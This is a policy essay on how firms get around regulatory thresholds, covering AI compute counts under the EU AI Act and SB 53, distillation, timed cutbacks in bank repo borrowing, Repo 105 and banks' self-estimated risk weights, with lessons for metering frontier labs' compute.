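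Nvidia acted openly and, on the public record, lawfully. BIS had to publish exact limits so that exporters could comply, and this let Nvidia design chips to fit under them. The A800 and H800 stayed outside the rules for about a year, and the H20 for longer. The 2022 rule still had some effect, because Chinese buyers got slower links between chips and had to work around them.

### What Europe and California count

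The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The act's recitals say that the count covers work meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 also treat later development by or on behalf of the original developer as part of the same model. A lab therefore can't restart the count by pausing partway through training and renaming the model.

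The Commission is more lenient with firms that modify somebody else's model. As a rough guide, they become responsible as developers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Without some such rule, a small business that adapted a large model for its own customers could take on duties written for a frontier lab.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. Both laws use their thresholds to decide who must report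 and manage risks, and neither bans training above them.

The one-third rule has a gap when firms modify a model one after another. For example, three unrelated firms could each modify a model originally trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, each adding 30 percent of the original training compute.

| Stage | Compute added | Share of original | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | — | — | 6.0 × 10^24 |
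| First firm | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Second firm | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Third firm | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30% | 11.4 × 10^24 |

Together the three firms add 90 percent of the model's original compute, although none of them adds more than a third. The final model has also passed 10^25 operations in total, so a regulator who looked at the third firm's share would reach a different answer from one who added up the model's whole history. Comparing each modification with the latest version instead of the original would widen the gap. The third firm's share would fall to 19 percent (1.8 out of 9.6), and three firms that each used almost the full third would leave the model with about 2.4 times its original compute.

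### Models that fall below the line anyway

A threshold can leave out the models that legislators had in mind even if nobody tries to avoid it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data about the company's training in response to OpenAI's suggestion of limits based on perplexity. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which cites a clarification on social media.

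Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The company is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and the forum's Vladimir Nesov thinks its largest model is likely above it. But some of SB 53's duties, including publishing a report at release, apply to each new frontier model, and Anthropic would not have those duties for a model below the threshold. Anthropic probably wasn't trying to avoid the law, since Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms and the company endorsed SB 53 before it passed into law.

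Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations, expected this problem. They write that the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year as algorithms and data improve, and they would let the treaty's parties change the thresholds. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. If efficiency tripled every year, a lab could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

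According to the forum post, Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, and estimates that a model as strong as Anthropic's best might still take about 10^26. Neither argument is a measurement, but a legislature choosing a threshold has to judge how much compute those abilities need.

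David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help richer labs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is less than tenfold for many leading models. This weakens the claim that 10^25 is far from the frontier, but not the concern about small firms.

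### What a lab can use instead of one large run

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The larger model is expensive to build, but generating answers with it is cheap. DeepSeek tested distillation in its 2025 paper on R1, using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It trained one through extensive reinforcement learning and the other on examples from R1. The copy trained through reinforcement learning solved 47 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, and the distilled copy solved 72.6 percent.

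A lab could use distillation to get around a ban on new training runs above some size. If it already owns a larger model trained before the ban, it could use that model to teach many successors, each with a small run of its own. Counting the compute used to generate the training examples would still miss most of the relevant compute unless the count also included the teacher's training. But if the teacher's full total counted towards every student model, a university that trains a tiny model on a chatbot's answers might need a licence. A legislature could count the teacher's total only for student models above a certain level of ability, or only when the same company controls both models.

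A distilled model doesn't usually surpass its teacher by imitation alone, so distillation spreads existing ability more easily than it raises the frontier. Reinforcement learning can raise the frontier. In figures from Kaplan reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured pretraining on different data and the tests used different settings, so small differences mean little.

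A limit on pretraining alone would therefore push labs towards reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this could make models harder to align with what people want. The European and Californian compute counts include reinforcement learning, so a lab can't use it to hide compute, but can still use it to get more ability out of the operations it is allowed.

The third substitute is to spend more compute when the model is used. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model given extra compute for each question could outperform a model 14 times its size when both used the same total compute. This worked on problems the small model could already sometimes solve, but larger models still did better on the hardest ones.

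Counts of training compute leave out the work that AI agents do after they are trained. For automated AI research that is a serious omission, because a lab's agents may spend days running experiments without any further training. A compute-share cap would count the compute they use in that time, which is a reason to combine it with a training threshold. Neither measures everything a lab needs to build a better model, but with both in place, a lab that moved effort from training to running agents would come closer to its cap.

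### Counting linked steps together

When a taxpayer divides one deal into several, American courts can use the step transaction doctrine to tax the formally separate steps as a single transaction. Courts use three main tests. The binding commitment test joins the steps if the parties were legally bound to take the later ones when they took the first. The end result test joins them if the parties intended a particular outcome from the start. The interdependence test joins them if the earlier steps would have made little sense without the later ones.

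In *Heyen v. United States* (1991), a federal appeals court applied the same idea to a threshold. A woman had given blocks of bank shares to 29 people, keeping the gifts within the $10,000 a year that a person could then give each recipient tax-free. Most of the recipients soon passed the shares to her family. The court treated those shares as gifts to the family, so the extra recipients did not increase the amount she could give tax-free.

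The doctrine would work well against a lab that split its own training run. If the lab planned one model from the start and trained it in three stages, the stages would meet the end result test, and probably the interdependence test if the unfinished versions were of little use. Planners sometimes respond by leaving time between steps so that each looks like a separate decision. A lab that did this would lose time, and the delay would achieve part of what legislators wanted.

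The doctrine would probably fail against the chain of three unrelated firms, because they had no commitment to each other and no common plan, and each produced something useful on its own. A regulator that cared about the final model would need each developer to pass on a running total with the model. Then the third firm would know it was raising the total from 9.6 × 10^24 to 11.4 × 10^24.

A running total makes the last firm to modify a model responsible for everyone else's compute. If the model was already at 9.99 × 10^24, a company could cross the threshold with a trivial modification. A legislature could exempt modifications below, say, 1 percent of the total, but it would then have to add up repeated small modifications by the same company. It could also leave the main duties with whichever firm had contributed the most compute, though that firm might not know what later firms had done.

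### Several metrics, and the power to change them

Adding a second metric makes a rule harder to avoid only if exceeding either limit is enough to trigger it. The 2022 chip rule applied to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing link speed alone. Under the 2023 rule, a high computing score was enough, and BIS could also restrict less powerful chips based on their density. A lab would have to stay below every threshold if a rule joined them with "or", but below only one if it joined them with "and".

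Legislators often protect small firms by joining tests with "and", so that a rule applies only when all of them are met. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at market prices (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). As compute gets cheaper, $10 million buys a larger run, so a cost test gradually exempts larger runs. The bill would also have raised the dollar figure with inflation, loosening the test further.

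A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, training above 10^26 operations and more than 500 staff working on AI. An efficient lab could easily fall below the compute figure, but it would have to become a much smaller company to fall below all six. But company size is a poor measure of what any one model can do, so it works better for deciding which companies to inspect than which experiments to stop.

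Someone has to update the threshold, whatever metric it uses. The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed that power. The state's technology department now reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a bill to adopt them.

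According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Compute fits all three criteria well, because labs plan it in advance and its use leaves records. Nobody can know a model's capabilities for certain until after training. The criteria therefore favour the kind of threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below.

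More discretion would let a regulator respond faster. Newsom's administration recommended in November giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But an agency that can tighten a limit quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. The American government reversed its control on Nvidia's H20 after about three months, without Nvidia redesigning the chip. A statute could make loosening slower than tightening, for example by requiring an agency to publish findings and observe a waiting period before raising a limit.

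### Naming the labs

A regulator can also designate a lab or model by name instead of relying on a numerical threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities, number of users or other evidence show that it is equivalent to models above that threshold. The American government did something similar in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, so Nvidia would have gained nothing by altering the H20 slightly.

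After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, designated four nonbank companies as potential dangers to the financial system: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. It chose them individually after studying their businesses, though it used size thresholds to decide which companies to examine. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. By late 2018 the council had lifted the other three designations.

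GE Capital was released from designation after selling most of its business, so designation pushed it to become less of a risk. The council also released AIG, which had shrunk considerably, and Prudential, which had not, and critics accused the council of giving up too easily. Designation is practical for AI because there are few frontier labs, and an agency could designate a lab that trained efficiently enough to stay below every compute threshold. The agency would need written criteria and enough recorded evidence to hold up in a lawsuit like MetLife's. It would also need to designate the lab's affiliates and successors, or the lab could move its next model to a company that wasn't designated.

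## Cutting back only when the count is taken

A lab that a regulator has designated by name may still be able to choose when its research takes place, even though it can't escape a limit by training smaller models. If the regulator checks the regulated quantity on known dates, the lab can cut back just before each date and start again just after it. This is called window dressing, and banks have done it since the 1800s, according to *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships*. Economists have measured it closely in banking because daily records of short-term borrowing survive, but window dressing by frontier labs is still an inference.

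### How a bank shrinks for a day

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, one firm sells securities to another and agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. The deal works like a secured loan. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan 2015) gives the example of a dealer that borrows $10 million overnight at an annual rate of 2 percent and repays $10,000,556. The lender holds Treasury notes worth $10,101,010 in the meantime, so it has a margin of about 1 percent if the dealer defaults.

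Banks lend much of this cash to clients such as hedge funds. The loans are very safe and earn little, but the leverage ratio counts them in full. Suppose a bank has $40 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of assets, including $200 billion of overnight loans that it funds by borrowing overnight. Its leverage ratio is 4 percent. If it doesn't renew the loans on 31 March and repays its own lenders, its assets fall to $800 billion and the ratio rises to 5 percent. It can make the same loans again on 1 April.

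Munyan studied confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 of the $1.7 trillion American market in which large dealers borrow through two clearing banks. American banks had to report both their average capital ratios over the quarter and the figures for its last day, while foreign banks reported only the last day. On the last day of the quarter, European banks' dealers borrowed $150.9 billion less than their usual $856 billion, a fall of about 18 percent. American banks' dealers usually borrowed about $725 billion, and their fall of $11.2 billion was too small to distinguish from chance. The whole market shrank by $169.4 billion, or about a tenth.

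The European dealers began to cut their borrowing at least five trading days before the end of the quarter, and they reversed more than half of the cut on the first day of the next quarter. They cut their borrowing in all 24 quarters that Munyan examined. At the ends of other months, when no report was due, their borrowing did not fall.

Munyan found several reasons to doubt that the lenders caused the drop by withdrawing their cash. Money market funds, which are among the main lenders, lost less than a tenth as much cash as the market did, and ended the quarter with nearly $20 billion that they could not invest. Foreign dealers' borrowing costs did not rise, as they would have if cash had been scarce. European banks with weaker capital ratios also made larger cuts. American and European banks differ in other ways, so comparing them can't prove that averaging caused all of the difference,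 but the timing of the drop is hard to explain without the reporting dates.

### What changed when regulators used averages

The Basel III reforms that followed the 2008 crisis introduced an international leverage ratio, which gave banks another reason to look smaller. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found in its 2018 annual report that major euro-area banks' year-end cuts in repo borrowing had grown from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion since banks began disclosing the ratio in 2015. The cuts were smaller at British and American banks, whose leverage ratios were based on averages.

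Liberty Street Economics' *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter‑End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017) found a similar divide. It also looked at a market where dealers trade with each other through a central clearing house. A bank that both borrows and lends there may report just the difference if the loans end on the same day. European banks' net lending averaged about $33 billion on ordinary days and less than $0.25 billion on the last day of the quarter. Yet their total borrowing and lending fell by less than $20 billion, so the reported figure shrank by more than the activity did. American banks did more business on those days, partly filling the gap. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), both foreign and American dealers probably moved some of their repo lending into central clearing at quarter-ends in 2023 and 2024 so that they could net more of it.

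Britain is a useful case because the same banks faced two methods of measurement. In 2016 the largest British banks calculated their leverage ratio from figures for the last day of each month, and in January 2017 they switched to daily averages for assets on their balance sheets. In a 2018 Bank of England working paper, Antonis Kotidis and Neeltje van Horen found that the dealers most constrained by the switch then did less repo business with small clients. The stricter count therefore changed what banks did throughout the month.

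### The largest banks in December

The biggest international banks must hold extra capital because their failure would do so much damage. The Basel Committee scores each bank on measures such as its size and its holdings of derivatives, and the score determines how much extra capital the bank must hold. The scores have depended mostly on figures for a single day, the last of the bank's financial year.

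The surcharge rises in steps, so a bank can sharply cut the capital it needs by slightly lowering its score at the right moment. A bank that scores 235 must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, while one that scores 225 must hold 1 percent. If a hypothetical bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets lowers its score from 235 to 225 for the last ten days of December, it needs $5 billion less capital. If the score were a daily average over the year, the same ten days would lower it only to 234.7.

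The Basel Committee found that banks were making sizeable adjustments around year-end, especially to derivatives, and attributed about half of the contractions it observed to window dressing (FX Markets, *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*). In 2024 it proposed scoring banks on averages over the year (Finadium, *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing*). It asked whether to average month-end, quarter-end or daily figures, and preferred daily ones (Retail Banker International, *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*). Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the committee lacked robust evidence of window dressing.

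The Basel Committee still used year-end figures from 2024 for its 2025 assessment. An American proposal would replace the 31 December snapshot with daily or monthly averages, according to *Basel III Endgame*, an analysis by the consultancy Onepoint. In 2019, the committee had already told large banks to disclose a version of the leverage ratio based on daily averages of their repo and similar deals, but it let national regulators decide whether to make a daily average binding.

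### Lehman's Repo 105

Munyan found no sign that the foreign dealers, when they sold assets before the quarter ended, had promised to buy them back. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had made that promise. Its scheme, called Repo 105, hid up to $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, according to Munyan's dissertation, *Short-Term Funding Markets and Systemic Risk* (2015).

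Accountants treat an ordinary repo as a loan and the borrower keeps the securities on its books, so one would not have helped Lehman. Lehman instead handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash, a much larger margin than usual. Under the accounting standard of the time, a seller kept control of its securities only if the cash it received would cover nearly all the cost of replacing them. Lehman reasoned that $100 was too little to replace $105 of securities, so it recorded a sale. It used the cash to repay other debts, which made the firm look smaller, and borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities back.

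The examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy found that no American law firm would confirm that these were true sales, so Lehman relied on an English firm's opinion and ran the deals through London. The examiner also found enough evidence to support claims against several executives and the auditor, Ernst & Young. The auditor maintained that the accounts had followed the rules, and in 2015 it paid $10 million to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general. In 2011 American standard-setters removed the test that Lehman had relied on, so a larger margin no longer lets a company book such a loan as a sale.

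### One month at an invented lab

A monthly compute report could give either one day's use or the total for the whole month. Suppose a lab with 100 units of compute has to keep restricted research below 35 percent of them. In a 30-day month, it uses 55 units for that research for the first 27 days and 20 units for the last three. A report based on the last day would show 20 percent, while one based on the whole month would show 51.5 percent.

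| Method of measurement | Reported research share |
|---|---|
| Last day of the month | 20% |
| Average of days 7, 14, 21 and 28 | 46.25% |
| One day chosen at random | 55% nine times in ten, otherwise 20% |
| Whole month | 51.5% |

The last-day reading puts the lab well under the cap, although it has given up only about 6 percent of its research for the month. The loss is even smaller if the lab saves up customers' less urgent jobs or routine tests for those three days. A few surprise readings would catch the lab almost as reliably as a full count. To comply over the whole month, the lab could run research at 55 percent for at most 12 days, with the other 18 at 20 percent.

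The full count should divide the month's research chip-hours by all its chip-hours. Averaging the daily percentages instead would let a lab understate its research share by returning rented chips when it cuts back on research. Suppose a lab uses 550 of 1,000 chips for research for half the month, then returns 800 chips and uses 30 of the remaining 200 for research. The daily percentages average 35, but research took 48 percent of the month's chip-hours. The dealers' netting suggests also counting every chip a lab rents, without subtracting those it rents out.

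Averages also allow bursts. A lab could put its entire fleet on restricted research for ten days, do none for the next twenty and report a monthly average of 33 percent. With an annual average, the burst could last four months. Bank supervisors can accept some variation because they mainly want banks to hold enough capital over time. A cap on self-improvement, however, is meant to prevent a sudden jump in capability, and a burst could produce one. A regulator could add a daily ceiling, perhaps at 45 percent, to the monthly limit.

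A drop at the end of the month wouldn't prove that a lab was window dressing, since it might finish projects then. The regulator could use Munyan's comparison and move the reading date without notice. If the drops had always coincided with the old date and stopped after the change, the lab would need to explain why.

### Waiting periods

SB 27's waiting period for new models raises a similar timing problem. Data Governance Signal describes a state power to delay or limit internal deployment of models that automate AI research, which would raise it too. A lab could start the restricted work early under another name, or save up work and release it when the wait ends. Neither has been documented at a frontier lab.

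The nearest precedent for an early start is in merger law. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before combining. Starting early is called gun-jumping. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that two oil companies, XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, had taken control of parts of a third, EP Energy, during the waiting period and had halted some of its drilling. The three companies paid a record $5.6 million to settle, about 0.4 percent of the $1.4 billion deal price. The legal test is who actually controls the business, so EP Energy's separate name was no defence.

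A lab's easiest way to start early may be to use an unfinished model. Labs save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from the final weeks may be nearly as capable as the finished version. If the rule covers only finished models, agents running on that copy can do research before the waiting period begins. The lab could also call the new model an update of an old one whose waiting period is over.

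A lab could also do the reverse, registering an early version to start the clock and training it further during the wait. A 30-day wait would then end on the day the much better final version was ready. The regulator could restart the clock whenever the model changed, but that would discourage labs from fixing safety faults. Exempting changes that don't raise scores on agreed capability tests would help, provided the lab had to record which saved copy each later version came from.

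Storing up work is harder to prevent, because much of it is ordinary planning. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 90 days and does 100 units of research a day, or 9,000 units per model. If 3,600 of those units need the new model, the lab can do other research during a 30-day wait and still finish all 9,000 on time, so the wait changes only the order of the work. If 7,200 units need the new model, only 6,000 fit in the 60 days after the wait. The wait therefore has more effect as more research depends on the newest models. It also slows any research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

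A broader kind of stockpile is easier to ban. During the wait, a lab might use the new model for permitted safety tests, keep the code and training examples it produced, and put them into the next training run as soon as it was allowed. If the delay is meant to give evaluators time to find faults, they should be able to examine that material before the lab uses it. A rule could apply the same wait to a model's output as to the model.

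### What continuous metering would need

To calculate a full month's total, an evaluator needs to know how many chips each project used and for how long. Labs already have much of this information, because the scheduling software for a large cluster normally logs each job's owner, chip count, and start and finish times. Cloud companies keep billing records for the chips they rent out, which would give the evaluator a second set of figures from outside the lab. OpenAI's account of how it reassigned chips over one week in August shows that at least one lab can break down some of its compute by class of model.

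Electricity records provide a rough check on the total, but they don't show what the chips were doing. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them draw up to 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If a lab reported switching off 800 of them for a day, but the servers containing those 800 chips drew 0.6 megawatts throughout, the report would be wrong.

Existing records would probably reveal a three-day cut at the end of a month. They are less reliable about what the work was for, because the scheduler stores whatever project name the lab gave it. Purpose is especially hard to track when chips are serving a model, since the same chips may run it for a customer and an internal research agent within the same second. The lab would have to keep its own agents' accounts separate from customers' and divide the compute between accounts by how much text the model processed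 for each.

Waiting periods also require a record linking every research job to the exact saved copy of the model that its agents used. A lab can identify each copy by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Even a trivial edit changes the code completely, so the code alone can't show that two copies are nearly the same model. The lab would also have to record how one was made from the other.

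The law would also have to say how long labs must keep these logs, since companies routinely delete old ones to save space. Each night a lab could send the evaluator a cryptographic hash of that day's records. The lab could still enter a false project name when it first made a record, but it could no longer change earlier records unnoticed after seeing that its monthly total was too high.

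## Letting the regulated firm measure itself

A regulator with complete logs would know how many chips a lab used and when, but some limits depend on a figure that takes judgement to produce, such as a measure of how capable a model is. Under Basel II, the international bank rules agreed in 2004, regulators let large banks produce such a figure themselves by estimating the risk of their own loans, and economists later checked the estimates against what happened to the loans. Nobody has documented a frontier lab biasing a measurement to escape a legal limit. But labs already judge whether they have crossed the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, and OpenAI has proposed limits based on a score that labs now calculate privately.

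### How banks calculated their own risk weights

Under Basel II's standardised approach, regulators set the risk weights, and a loan to a company without a credit rating usually had a weight of 100 percent. A bank could instead use the internal ratings-based approach if its supervisor approved its models. The bank then estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year and, in the advanced version, the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Regulators supplied the formula that converted these estimates into a capital requirement.

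The formula takes the bank's estimate of the default rate in an average year and works out how high the rate would go in the worst year in a thousand. Banks are supposed to cover average losses from their ordinary income, so the formula subtracts them:

Capital per dollar lent = share lost in a default × (bad-year default rate − average default rate) × adjustment for the loan's length

The bad-year rate is Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)], where p is the bank's estimate of the average default rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R is a correlation, set by the regulators, that reflects how much borrowers tend to default together. The table applies the formula to $100 million of company loans with two and a half years left to run. The bank expects to lose 45 percent of a loan if the borrower defaults.

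| Bank's estimate of the default rate | Bad-year default rate | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 70% | $5.6 million |
| 1% | 14.0% | 92% | $7.4 million |
| 2% | 19.0% | 115% | $9.2 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of borrowers' yearly default rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent needs about a quarter less capital for the same loans. A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong. In a portfolio of 200 borrowers, the change means expecting one default a year instead of two, so it could take many years of results to tell which estimate is right.

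A bank can also change its model when it is close to a limit. According to a 2013 US Senate investigation, a trading unit at JPMorgan exceeded a limit on its estimated daily losses in January 2012. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the estimate roughly in half and brought the unit back under the limit. JPMorgan said the old model had overstated the risk. The unit's positions went on to lose more than $6 billion. JPMorgan returned to the old model in May, and its own review later found spreadsheet errors in the new one.

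### What happened to the loans

In 2007, German banks began using their own models to calculate capital requirements, and they moved their loans to the new approach in stages. This let Behn, Haselmann and Vig use records of individual loans to compare the two approaches in *The limits of model-based regulation* (*Journal of Finance*, 2022). According to the 2016 version, the banks' risk estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than the other loans but much lower risk weights.

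*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, an earlier study of the German credit register, found that banks did not underestimate defaults on loans that remained under the traditional approach. The financial crisis, which began soon after the change, therefore probably does not explain the underestimates on loans under the new approach. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the new approach, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. As the table shows, a bank that reports a default rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 2 percent holds about a fifth less capital than the formula requires at the true rate. Behn and colleagues also found that large banks' capital charges fell and that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted models.

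The American evidence comes from syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower under the same contract and so should report similar probabilities of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where an underestimate would save more capital or be harder to detect. The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans.

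In the 2014 version of the paper, Plosser and Santos report a maximum gap of 1 percentage point in estimated default rates, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as 33 percent, which would raise a 9 percent ratio to 12 percent. Presentation slides on the same research, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, report a smaller maximum effect, a 20 percent cut in risk-weighted assets, which would raise a 9 percent ratio to 11.25 percent.

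Honest banks also disagree about risk. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and found wide differences in their default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces part of the disagreement to differences between credit models, and part to banks' incentives and private information. A supervisor who finds two different estimates for one borrower therefore can't assume that either bank is gaming the rules. The evidence of gaming is that a bank's estimates fall when it is short of capital.

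Regulators can compare banks' models more easily by giving every bank the same borrowers to assess. The Basel Committee did this with 32 banks in 2013. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, differences between the models could move the ratio by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, although most banks were within one point.

### Backstops that ignore the bank's own model

The simpler backstop is the leverage ratio, which Basel III requires to be at least 3 percent. The other is the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standardised approach would give. If the standardised figure is $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to count $72.5 billion, and lowering its estimates further wouldn't reduce that amount.

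The best-known evidence for simple limits comes from *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 paper by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England. They examined about 100 of the world's largest banks as they stood just before the financial crisis. The leverage ratio helped distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, while the risk-weighted ratio did not. They argued that a complicated rule can fit past data closely and still predict badly, especially when crises are rare. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists who studied German banks also concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would work better, and criticised Basel III for adding complexity while still relying on models.

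But a flat limit can push a bank towards riskier assets. At 3 percent, $100 million of government bonds and $100 million of risky company loans both require $3 million of capital. A bank constrained only by this limit has a reason to choose the loans, because they earn more for the same capital. Santos and co-authors (2018) found a similar response to rules based on credit ratings. Among loans that the rules treated alike, banks with less capital chose those most likely to lose money when the whole economy did badly.

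This cost seems real but smaller than the benefit. Michael Grill and colleagues at the European Central Bank and the Bank of England found that European banks constrained by a leverage ratio took somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than offset that risk. In 2021, Marcus Buckmann and colleagues at the Bank of England tested how well simple rules would have identified the banks that failed in the crisis. A combination of a leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding raised fewer false alarms than any of the three alone. This supports using a crude limit alongside a detailed one.

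The output floor has a different weakness, because it depends on the standardised weights being accurate. If they exaggerate the risk of safe mortgages, the floor penalises a bank whose lower estimates are correct. Setting the floor at 72.5 percent limits this penalty by letting banks keep part of the benefit of their models, but it also leaves them some room to game the rules. There is little evidence yet on how banks respond because the floor is still being phased in. The EU's floor is 55 percent in 2026 and will reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with some concessions lasting until the end of 2032. Britain plans to start in 2027 and also reach the full level in 2030. Canada stopped at 67.5 percent in 2025 and postponed further increases indefinitely.

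The United States has not implemented the Basel version of the floor, but its largest banks must already calculate their capital ratios with and without their own models and meet the requirement with the worse result. In November 2025, American regulators loosened the other backstop by reducing the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks. They argued that the requirement discouraged low-risk business such as dealing in government bonds.

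Bank rules also penalize banks whose models turn out to be wrong. Under an older rule for trading losses, a bank estimated the daily loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and regulators multiplied that estimate by at least three to set its capital requirement. If actual losses exceeded the estimate on ten or more days out of about 250, the multiplier rose to four, so a bank that underestimated its losses could face a higher requirement. This works because estimates of trading losses can be checked against results every day, whereas a bad model of loan defaults takes years to detect.

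### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that labs use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If there are N tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N:

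Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, would be about 0.69. Lower scores mean better predictions. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI reports log-perplexity and tests its models on its own internal code.

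OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the correct token rose from about 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't claim to know what they will be.

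Pachocki wants labs to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A lab would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea on 30 November but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the limit.

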